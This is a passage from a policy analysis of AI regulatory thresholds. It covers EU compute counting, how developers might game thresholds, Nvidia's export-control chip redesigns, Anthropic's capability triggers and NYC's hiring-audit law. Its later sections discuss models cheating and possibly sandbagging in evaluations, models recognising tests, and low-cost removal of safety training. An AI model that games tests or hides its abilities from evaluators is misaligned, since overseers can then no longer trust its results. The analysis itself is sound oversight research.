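### Estimating the figure

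In an annex to its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) describes two methods. The hardware method multiplies four numbers, C = N × L × H × U:

- **N** is the number of chips.
- **L** is the number of seconds they run.
- **H** is the number of operations each chip could perform per second at its peak.
- **U** is the share of that peak the chips reach on average.

The parameter method multiplies six by the numbers of parameters and tokens.

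Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 16 trillion tokens. It uses 10,000 chips for 28 days, or about 2.42 million seconds. Each chip can perform at most 10^15 operations a second and averages 40 per cent of that rate.

- The hardware method gives 10,000 × 2.42 million × 10^15 × 0.4, or about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP.
- The parameter method gives 6 × 10^11 × 1.6 × 10^13, or 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

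Both figures are just below the European threshold. But if the chips averaged 45 per cent of their peak, the hardware method would give 1.09 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. The company can't measure this percentage until after training, so it has to guess beforehand.

The Commission accepts any method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported estimate. A company that reports 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP might therefore have used as much as 1.25 × 10^25. The company should document its assumptions and uncertainties and report a figure that reflects its best judgement. But a developer slightly above the threshold may find it easier to report a low but defensible estimate than to train a smaller model.

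The parameter method works only for "dense" models, in which every token passes through all the parameters. In a sparse model, each token uses only some of them. Suppose a sparse model has 600 billion parameters, uses 40 billion for each token, and is trained on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP with all the parameters and 3.6 × 10^24 with only the active ones. The lower figure is much closer to the number of operations the chips performed, so a very large model can fall well below the threshold without any gaming.

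### What counts

The AI Act's preamble refers to "cumulative" compute, which includes compute used before release for any work meant to make the model more capable. The Commission decided it could not list everything this covers, so it gave some examples and a general rule to count any compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

| Use of compute | Counts toward 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Main training run and fine-tuning | Yes |
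| Generating training data that is not public, including discarded data | Yes |
| Earlier training of any existing model whose parameters go into the new one | Yes |
| Generating training data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a "parent" model whose knowledge passes to the new one by distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that grade answers during training | No |
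| Exploratory research and failed experiments in generating data | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |

Distillation means training a model, usually a smaller one, to imitate another. Leaving safety tests out of the compute count makes sense, since a developer near the threshold would otherwise have a reason to test less.

In the example above, suppose 1 trillion of the 16 trillion tokens came from the company's own unreleased model, which has 400 billion parameters. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so this adds 8 × 10^23 FLOP and brings the total to 1.04 × 10^25. If the company had generated ten times as much text and kept only the best tenth, it would have to add 8 × 10^24 FLOP. If the same text had come from a public collection, it would add nothing. The Commission excludes public synthetic text because developers may be unable to tell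 it from other public text.

Abandoned training runs are harder to classify. Suppose a run goes wrong after three weeks and the company restarts from a copy it saved after two. The third week of training changed the model's parameters, but the released model does not include those changes. The Commission's examples do not cover this case, and a developer could reasonably argue for or against counting that week's compute.

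Experts also disagree about whether to count the compute used for fine-tuning. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argued against counting it because the research linking compute to performance concerned the main training run, fine-tuning used little compute by comparison, and developers repeat it so often that measuring it would be impractical. The second reason has since become weaker. According to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by the research organisation Epoch AI, most language models used to receive about 100 times as much compute in the main run as in all later training. From about September 2024, new techniques for training models to reason step by step made this later training far more productive. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could expand it tenfold every four months.

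### Three predictions

The evidence from planning and from other thresholds suggests three things about developers' behaviour:

- **Bunching:** developers that would otherwise finish slightly above a threshold will finish, or report finishing, slightly below it. Those far above will not.
- **Uncounted inputs:** developers will get more of their models' performance from distillation, reuse of existing models and computation at the time of use.
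- **Disputes over counting:** arguments about what to include will be more common than invented figures, because one person can choose a low estimate but a large lie needs many people to keep quiet.

### Models near the thresholds

Epoch AI has listed publicly known models that developers probably trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. There were about 20 at the end of 2024 and 33 by mid-2025.

| Estimated training compute | Models |
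|---|---|
| 1.0 to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 6 |
| 1.6 to 2.5 × 10^25 | 7 |
| 3.0 to 6.4 × 10^25 | 10 |
| Above 10^26 | 2 |
| Probably above 10^25, but with no figure | 8 |
| Probably below 10^25, but possibly above | 22 |

Six models were trained with between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the threshold, where there should be a gap if developers were avoiding it. This is poor evidence against avoidance because all six date from before August 2025, when the duties began, and their providers have until August 2027 to comply.

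The estimates are also too rough. For Inflection-2.5, one of the six, the developer said it had used 40 per cent as much compute as OpenAI's GPT-4. That implies about 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, but Epoch AI raised the figure to 10^25 because it assumed the model used at least as much as its weaker predecessor. Another estimate, for Mistral Large, comes from the model's training cost and the price of renting chips.

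When developers reveal too little, Epoch AI often infers training compute from benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, at 1.5 × 10^25, wrongly placing it above the European threshold. Even the entries that Epoch AI labels "confident" may be off by a factor of three in either direction, so the true figure behind an estimate of 9 × 10^24 could be anywhere from 3 × 10^24 to 2.7 × 10^25. The study of the American fuel tax could detect bunching because official ratings distinguished 14.4 from 14.5 miles per gallon, a far finer distinction than outside estimates of training compute can make.

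Compute estimates can show which developers are far from a threshold. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26 FLOP, at about 4.6 × 10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumed that the compute of the largest training run would keep growing 4.6-fold a year. At anything near that rate, the largest runs of late 2026 would exceed 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the European threshold. A company training at that scale would not cut a flagship model's training compute a hundredfold to avoid some testing and paperwork.

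Bunching is more likely among second-tier developers and at the 10^26 threshold in the American states. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a low scenario of 10 and a high scenario of 80. Epoch counts each large training run once, however many versions the developer later releases, so regulators may face more products than that.

The AI Office may already be collecting better data. It sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers. Mätzler writes that the AI Office expects providers to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk. If the replies include compute estimates for models below 10^25, the AI Office could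 look for a cluster just under the threshold, though it has to keep companies' trade secrets confidential. To tell whether companies had trained smaller models or chosen low estimates, it would have to examine the assumptions behind each figure.

### Inputs that stay out of the count

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examined four techniques that could make a model more capable than its counted compute suggests. The Commission's guidelines, issued later, settled some of the questions they raised.

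| Technique | Pistillo and Villalobos's estimate | Treatment in the Commission's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning an existing model | Measurable improvement once it exceeds about 14 per cent of the original compute | Counted |
| Reusing a model to teach another, as in distillation | Up to about a tenfold saving in training compute | The parent's training is not counted |
| Enlarging a trained model and training it further | Saving of 20 to 76 per cent | Earlier training is counted |
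| Using more compute for each answer | About a hundredfold saving, for 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per answer | Not counted |

These are rough estimates from experiments that other researchers designed for different purposes. They also overlap, so nobody should multiply them together.

Europe's rules partly close the fine-tuning gap by requiring a company that fine-tunes its own model to add the new compute to the old. A different company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. Slaughter and May explain that the Commission treats that fraction as a sign of a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Pistillo and Villalobos suggested that the United States count fine-tuning above 15 per cent. If a company modified another company's model using 25 per cent of the original compute, the fine-tuning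 would count under their proposal, but the company would not become a provider in Europe.

The compute count for a distilled model excludes the compute used to train its parent, the model it learns from. Suppose a developer trains a parent model with 10^26 FLOP and then uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train a smaller model that learns from it. If the developer releases only the smaller model, its count is 5 × 10^24 FLOP plus any compute used to generate private training data, even though the parent's training contributed a good deal to what the smaller model can do.

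Every threshold also leaves out inference, the computation a model performs when someone uses it. In Ansari's example, a capability needs 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can reason at length or make many attempts.

However, a developer pays for training once but for inference every time the model answers. Suppose training costs $100 million and each answer costs a tenth of a cent. Cutting the training cost a hundredfold saves $99 million, but if each answer then needs 100 times as much compute, it costs 10 cents. The extra inference cost cancels the saving after a billion answers, which a popular chatbot could reach quickly. Avoiding a threshold this way would therefore be expensive for a mass-market product. It would cost far less for someone who needs only a few thousand answers, which might be enough for a person trying to design a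 weapon.

### Avoidance or ordinary cost-cutting?

AI companies have moved toward these techniques, which fits the prediction about uncounted inputs. But the techniques also save money, so the companies would probably have adopted them anyway. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

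The savings are much larger than the likely cost of regulation. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so a saving of 1 per cent would be worth almost $100 million a quarter. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some AI systems and models. The systemic-risk duties may cost more, but probably not enough to change how a leading company trains its models.

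GPT-5 shows how easily one could mistake cost-cutting for an attempt to avoid a threshold. OpenAI released it in August 2025, the month the European duties began, and it probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out that February. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so GPT-5 was probably below the 10^26 threshold that California adopted soon afterward. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for its main training run if OpenAI had continued its earlier pattern.

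Epoch AI has a more convincing explanation. The new reasoning techniques could match a model's performance with about a tenth of the compute in the main training run. OpenAI had not yet learned to apply them to its largest models, and it faced competitive pressure to release something soon. GPT-4.5 was already below 10^26, so OpenAI didn't need to use less compute to stay under California's threshold. Epoch AI also expected OpenAI's next flagship to use more compute than GPT-4.5, which would make little sense if OpenAI were trying to stay below a threshold.

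If developers are limiting their training compute to avoid the rule, and not just to cut costs, the change should be largest among those near the threshold and begin around the time the rule took effect. Similar developers outside the rule's reach should not make it. The clearest sign of avoidance would be a company accepting higher total costs to keep its counted compute down, for example by running a small model for a long time when a larger one would have been cheaper.

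Yew and colleagues looked for lawful ways to defeat the AI Act's purpose. They found little documentation of companies using them so far, so they relied partly on precedents from other fields. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, some seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create crops that had similar qualities but did not count as genetically modified. Distillation can likewise produce a similar model through a process that the rule does not measure. But breeders might have had reasons to use radiation besides avoiding regulation, just as AI developers have other reasons to distil.

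### Nvidia's chips for China

The clearest documented case in AI policy of designing a product around a numerical limit involves chips. The American export rule of October 2022 required a licence to export a chip to China only if the chip reached two limits. The first was a processing score of 4,800, which is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The second was a rate of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips, which matters because training a large model requires thousands of chips to work together.

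Nvidia's A100 and H100 reached both limits. For the Chinese market, Nvidia made versions called the A800 and H800, which had the same processing score but exchanged data more slowly.

| Chip | Processing score | Data exchange (gigabytes per second) | Licence needed under the 2022 rule? | Under the 2023 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
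| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |

The new chips complied with the rule but largely defeated its purpose. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, one of the best openly available models of its time, on H800s.

In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the limit on data exchange and restricted chips by their processing score. It also added a measure of performance density, the score divided by the chip's area, so that buyers could not get around the rule by combining many smaller chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had a much lower processing score but very fast memory. Fast memory is especially useful for inference, and the new measures did not capture inference performance well. The government began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025, then agreed that summer to grant them.

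By late 2026 the government was also regulating who could use the chips. Chinese companies had been renting advanced chips in data centres abroad, which gave them computing power without importing the chips. According to Morrison Foerster, a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Ansari (2026) had pointed out in April, in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, that the chip controls assumed such access could be prevented but provided no way to prevent it.

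Nvidia twice reduced what the rule measured and kept as much as it could of what its customers wanted. AI developers have a weaker reason to do the same. Without a licence, Nvidia would have lost sales in one of its largest markets, whereas a developer that crosses a compute threshold can still sell its model. But chip specifications are public, so the Commerce Department could see what Nvidia had done and respond within a year. A regulator might take much longer to notice that a developer had redesigned its training process around a threshold.

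### Arguments over the count

Disputes over how to count training compute are easy to find. Heim and Koessler disagreed with the drafters of the AI Act about fine-tuning. Orrick recorded that the Commission raised its lower threshold from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP after consultation. The final guidelines excluded the parent model's training compute from a distilled model's total, but two months later Epoch AI was still asking whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that wrote its data.

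In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommended counting everything that directly updates the parameters of a released model, with exceptions only under clear criteria. They found the term "cumulative compute" hard to apply. Among the developers of reasoning models, only DeepSeek had explained its training methods in detail, so the researchers relied partly on informal conversations with companies' employees.

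No developer is publicly known to have invented a compute figure. This fits the prediction, but it is weak evidence because such a case would be hard to discover. Ansari notes that the EU and the United States relied on self-reported compute figures and had no independent technical means of checking them. The Commission has been able to impose fines only since August 2026.

A developer that wants a lower figure also has little need to invent one, because it has a 30 per cent margin and several open questions about what to include. If the Commission narrowed the margin and settled those questions, honest estimates would be easier to compare, and a developer determined to stay below the threshold would be more likely to have to lie or train a smaller model. More reports might then be false, even if gaming declined overall.

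### Is compute still a useful first filter?

Erben and colleagues defend compute as the best measure available before a model's release. It tends to rise with capability, and developers can estimate it before they start training. Outsiders could in principle check it without seeing trade secrets, for instance through the companies that rent out the chips. It also rises with cost, so the rules apply to companies that can afford to follow them. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute only to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny, since the same amount of compute produces more capable models every year.

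Sara Hooker criticises compute thresholds on the grounds that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable and that more compute does not always mean more risk (summarised in Ansari's *Beyond Training*). Erben and colleagues partly agree. They write that capability has become less closely tied to the compute used in the main training run, and that frequent updates make it hard to tell a new model from a modified one.

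Training compute is already a poor guide to which of the largest models are most capable. Epoch AI found that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more, but it did not clearly outperform competitors' best models.

But a filter only has to shorten a long list of models to one that a regulator can examine, while keeping the dangerous models on it. It does not have to rank them. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, about ten times as many as it later listed above 10^25. The list above 10^25 included the flagship models of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It left out OpenAI's small reasoning models, such as o3-mini and o4-mini, which were probably below that threshold.

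The list of models above the threshold will grow. Epoch AI projected more than 200 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2030, and a fixed threshold at 10^25 would cover even more. Meanwhile, distillation and additional inference compute allow smaller models to do what only the largest could do a year or two earlier. A fixed threshold will therefore cover more models that are no longer remarkable and miss some that deserve attention. Raising it would exclude unremarkable models but miss more of those that deserve attention.

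Ansari concludes that compute is still useful for an initial selection of models but is not enough on its own. This seems right if the regulator can also cover models that the compute threshold misses, such as distilled ones. The Commission can do so through its power to designate models, but California has no way to do so.

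## Thresholds based on dangerous capabilities

A compute threshold is only an estimate of how dangerous a model might be. A capability trigger depends on tests of the model itself, so a distilled model is not exempt just because its own training took fewer operations. But the duties begin only once the developer finds the dangerous ability, so the developer has a reason not to look very hard.

### How a trigger works

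A trigger specifies an ability and what the developer will do once a model has it. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, covers four abilities and has been in force since 8 July.

| Ability | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|
| Significantly helping people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Filter dangerous requests, exempt trusted users, look for ways around the filters, tighten security |
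| Replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new types of chemical or biological weapon | Apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers |
| Sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets | Report on what the models can do, how they behave and how the company monitors them |
| Automating or dramatically speeding up research in key fields (for now, Anthropic tests only AI research) | Log all critical AI development, attempt ambitious security projects, publish reports with outside review |

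Anthropic has used three methods to test whether its models can help with biological weapons: automated tests, expert red teaming (specialists probing the model for dangerous assistance) and uplift trials, which measure how much better people do with the model's help. The policy does not say what result would cross a threshold. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on the tests that will decide whether a model has crossed one.

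Anthropic's own specialists assess the risks and draft a public report every three to six months. The chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models. Anthropic must accept an outside review if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also approves the choice of reviewers, asks for one. Even without a request from the trust, it must accept a review if a model has crossed the AI research threshold and the public report omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk.

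The other leading developers have similar frameworks. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) describes OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as setting capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and controls on release. OpenAI's 2025 version covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model at its "high" level needs safeguards before release, and one at its "critical" level needs them during development too. Google DeepMind uses tests meant to warn it before a model reaches a "critical capability level". Toh and Jain point out that developers apply these frameworks to their own models without independent verification.

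According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, company frameworks served as a foundation for the California, New York and European laws. California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish but lets them choose the triggers and tests. European law does not specify a test result that would require stricter safeguards.

### Weak tests, convenient tests and late tests

A Soviet director who revealed spare capacity could expect a harder target the next year, a pattern known as the ratchet effect. Similarly, a developer that finds a dangerous ability in a model has to add safeguards to that model, and probably to its successors, which will usually be at least as capable. If the ratchet effect applies here, developers will put less effort into elicitation (getting a model to show its full ability in a test), choose tests that their models are less likely to pass, and test late.

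Invented results should be rarer because they need more people to cooperate. Anthropic promises to share its unredacted reports with at least 200 employees and lets staff report breaches of the policy anonymously. An employee could recognise a false score, but might not object to a test that stopped a little early.

A model's measured capability can depend heavily on elicitation, including how many attempts the model is allowed. If it succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

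| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | At least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 10 per cent | 63 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 40 per cent | 99 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 65 per cent | Over 99.9 per cent |

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, but real attempts tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller. Repeated attempts also help only someone who can recognise a success. That is easy when a program either breaks into a computer or does not, but a biologist might need weeks in a laboratory to check each answer. A developer could therefore have good reasons to report the result of a single attempt, even though a patient attacker would try more than once.

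According to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or prompting the model to reason step by step. It saw little risk that this had led it to substantially underestimate the model's capabilities. It had also finished one round of tests three days late, and said the delay gave staff time to improve their elicitation.

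Anthropic then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. This improved the tests but delayed discovery. If a model crosses a threshold at a random moment between tests, the average wait for the next test rises from six weeks to three months. Either the ratchet effect or inexperience could have caused the lapses, but Anthropic's decision to publish them makes deliberate understatement less likely.

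Anthropic's current policy requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. The 30 days start when the company reaches that conclusion, so it can delay publication by taking longer to decide.

Outsiders would struggle to object to a weak test, because there is no agreed standard to compare it with. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) mentions the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation.

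### How much the set-up matters

A model's score also depends on the set-up, which includes its instructions, its tools and the software that connects it to the test. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, verified the score. On the standard set-up Astra scored 70.3 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent, so the ranking of the two models depends on Astra's set-up.

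If ARC-AGI-3 measured a dangerous ability, which it does not, and a rule required stricter safeguards at a score of 80 per cent, Astra would be well below the threshold in one honestly run test and well above it in another.

A perfect score on a famous test is good publicity, so OpenAI had a reason to look for the best set-up. It would have less reason to do so when testing whether Astra could help build a weapon. A regulator could therefore ask developers how much staff time and computing they devote to each kind of test, and how many set-ups they try. If they consistently devote much less to tests that could bring new duties, their low scores on those tests deserve less trust.

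### Developers make money from capability

The main objection to this comparison is that AI developers sell what their models can do. A Soviet director gained little from showing that a factory could produce far more than the plan required, but a developer can win customers and investors by showing that its model is the most capable. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) advertises that the model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A company that publishes such claims is not hiding its model's general ability.

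Given this objection, developers are unlikely to understate their models' abilities in all areas. But they might still do so in biology, cybersecurity and AI research, where a strong result can bring new duties, while showing everything their models can do in coding, mathematics and finance.

In biology, few customers want help with weapons, but safeguards also block legitimate work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of blocked biology requests to the model by about 85 per cent. Anthropic wanted to stop the filters from rejecting harmless requests, though it kept blocking work, such as virology and toxicology, that could also be used to cause harm. A developer that found no dangerous ability in its model could avoid annoying customers with such filters.

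In cybersecurity, the dangerous ability is also a selling point, because companies will pay for a model that finds flaws in their software before attackers do. Anthropic did not play down this ability when it documented Mythos 5, which it described as the most capable model it had evaluated on cyber tasks. But none of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy specifically concerns cyberattacks, so a high score has less serious consequences for Anthropic than it might for a company with such a threshold. OpenAI's framework does have one, so comparing how thoroughly the two companies test for hacking would be informative.

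In **AI research**, a strong result appeals to investors but can also lead to new duties, so the incentives conflict.

Developers can also keep advertising an ability while restricting who can use it. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Anthropic sells Fable, which has strong safeguards, to everyone and Mythos to organisations it has vetted. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5 passed certain risky requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, while Anthropic said Fable 5 beat its competitors on every benchmark. If a developer can meet its duties this way without weakening its main product, it has less reason to understate what its model can do. But an outsider who tests Fable 5 on dangerous biology may be getting answers from Opus 4.8.

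### The biology judgement on Mythos 5.2

Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as able to help with known types of biological weapon but judged it did not meet the threshold for new ones. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

In November 2026 Anthropic reached the same conclusion about new weapons for Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results of a trial in which 32 people used the model on two research scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth elements. Twenty-seven of them said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5.

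No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model cited papers of little relevance and overestimated the novelty of minor changes. The model saved people much more time than its predecessor did, but what they produced probably would not have worked. Anthropic had not said beforehand how it would weigh the time saved against the quality of the reports.

Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but wanted to know what higher number would have changed it. He also doubted that this method would predict a sudden jump in ability. Each model does a little better than the last, so there may never be one result that obviously crosses the threshold. A number fixed in advance would make it harder to explain away a high score, but would also give developers a clear level to stay below.

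Participants also reported serious operational problems, which Anthropic said were related to particular products and tools and not necessarily caused by the model. Like the standard set-up for ARC-AGI-3, these problems may have kept the results below what the model could do. They probably don't matter much if Mythos 5.2 is far below the threshold, but they could matter a great deal if it is close.

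The judgement may have made little practical difference for Mythos 5. According to the news site gentic.news, Anthropic added safeguards against both kinds of weapon even though it concluded that the model met only the lower threshold. The site also argues that poor measurement makes developers more likely to conclude that a model has not crossed a threshold, and proposes intermediate warning levels to counter this. A developer could then add some safeguards without first proving that its model was dangerous.

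### The AI research threshold

Conventional tests are no longer much use for deciding whether AI is speeding up AI research. Models now solve nearly all the tasks in many of them, so the tests can't show how much the models have improved. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, found in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's February 2026 conclusion about this risk rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. Anthropic wrote that month that ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold it then used required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

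Under the current policy, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A doubling in the speed of AI progress also meets the threshold if automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling means making two years' usual progress in one year, so if effective computing power normally grew 9-fold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold.

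Anthropic's public report of August 2026 stated that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes what METR found in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from one of Anthropic's indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before. At that rate, effective computing power in the example above would grow 76-fold instead of 81-fold.

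METR also made its own estimates for October 2026. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports how much they vary with the method:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed of progress compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main benchmark analysis | About 1.9 times |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from other companies included | 1.4 times |

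These measurements cannot distinguish 1.97 from 2, so a company that would rather not cross the threshold can defend a figure just below it, as a developer near a compute threshold can defend a low estimate of its training compute. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) concluded from METR's work that Anthropic had crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Mowshowitz also objected to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold.

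Anthropic's public statement matched its central estimate, so it was not false. But it left out how close the estimate was to the threshold of two and how uncertain Anthropic was, which made the threshold seem further away. These omissions are the closest public example of the selective understatement that the ratchet effect predicts.

It does not show that Anthropic was trying to avoid duties. According to Cotra, the company said in an investor filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Concern about competitors could also explain some of its reticence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. Whatever the motive, readers cannot check the conclusion themselves.

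### Moonshot's lower hacking score

The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the Chinese company Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent.

A hacking test is meant to show how much a model could help an attacker, so if Kimi has really become less useful to attackers, Moonshot has done what a regulator would want. The company also disclosed the reduction, which it would be unlikely to do if it were trying to conceal an ability.

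But the improvement in safety may be small. Moonshot's previous model scored 33 per cent, so removing the material erased only about a sixth of the new model's gain. Moonshot also published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) in November, so other people can train it further. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of an open model with 70 billion parameters for less than $200. Restoring missing knowledge may cost more than training a model to stop refusing requests, but anyone who could restore it cheaply would have a more dangerous model than the score of 81 suggests.

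Testers could give the model unfamiliar hacking tasks. If it also did worse on those, its hacking ability would really have declined. A drop only on the original test would look more like gaming. Testers could also measure how much further training it took to restore the old score. Without such checks, Moonshot's action looks more like compliance than gaming.

Bunching just below a capability trigger is weaker evidence of gaming than bunching just below a compute threshold. A developer can stay under a compute threshold by training a model with slightly less compute, which may leave its dangerous abilities intact. But some developers whose models score just below a capability trigger might have deliberately made them less dangerous, as the rule intended.

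### Evidence of deliberate understatement

No developer is publicly known to have weakened a test to avoid a capability trigger. Anthropic's admitted lapses in elicitation and its cautious wording about AI research fit the prediction, but both have plausible innocent explanations. Most of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic because it has published a great deal and given METR unusual access. Companies that disclose less may have done better or worse.

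Some evidence points the other way. In 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 while still unsure whether it had reached the threshold. A commentary on its later safety report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company disclosed a previously missed eleven-month gap in its filters for chemical and biological weapons. A company mainly interested in minimising its duties would probably have done neither. But both actions concern safeguards, so they are weak evidence of how hard Anthropic tries to find new abilities.

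Models can also underperform in tests, whether or not their developers want them to. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes checking OpenAI's GPT-5 for this, partly by using AI to review the model's written reasoning. The review found many cases of cheating, but METR judged that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. OpenAI's answers to a list of questions about the model increased METR's confidence in the results. Such checks have become more important as models improve. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

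Giving the same model to outside testers would provide better evidence about developers. If the testers found much more ability in biology or AI research than the developer had reported, but about the same in coding and mathematics, selective understatement would be a likely explanation. If they found more ability in every subject, the developer was probably just bad at testing.

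## Evaluation scores that the law requires

A score that the law requires is a minimum, like a Soviet output target, so a developer gains by testing often, looking for the set-up that scores best and publishing its highest result. The likely distortions are inflated scores and neglect of whatever the score leaves out.

Few laws require a score from an AI system yet, but New York City's Local Law 144 does. Enacted in 2021, it was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It covers software that employers use to select or score people for jobs and promotions. An employer must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since 5 July 2023.

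### The impact ratio

The auditor works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants whom the software puts forward. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply, and the software puts forward 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. If the software gives applicants a score, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median in place of the selection rate.

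Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, but a ratio of 0.8 works as a floor. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring method disadvantages a group, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.7 therefore gives useful evidence to those agencies and to any rejected applicant who wants to sue.

### Who published an audit

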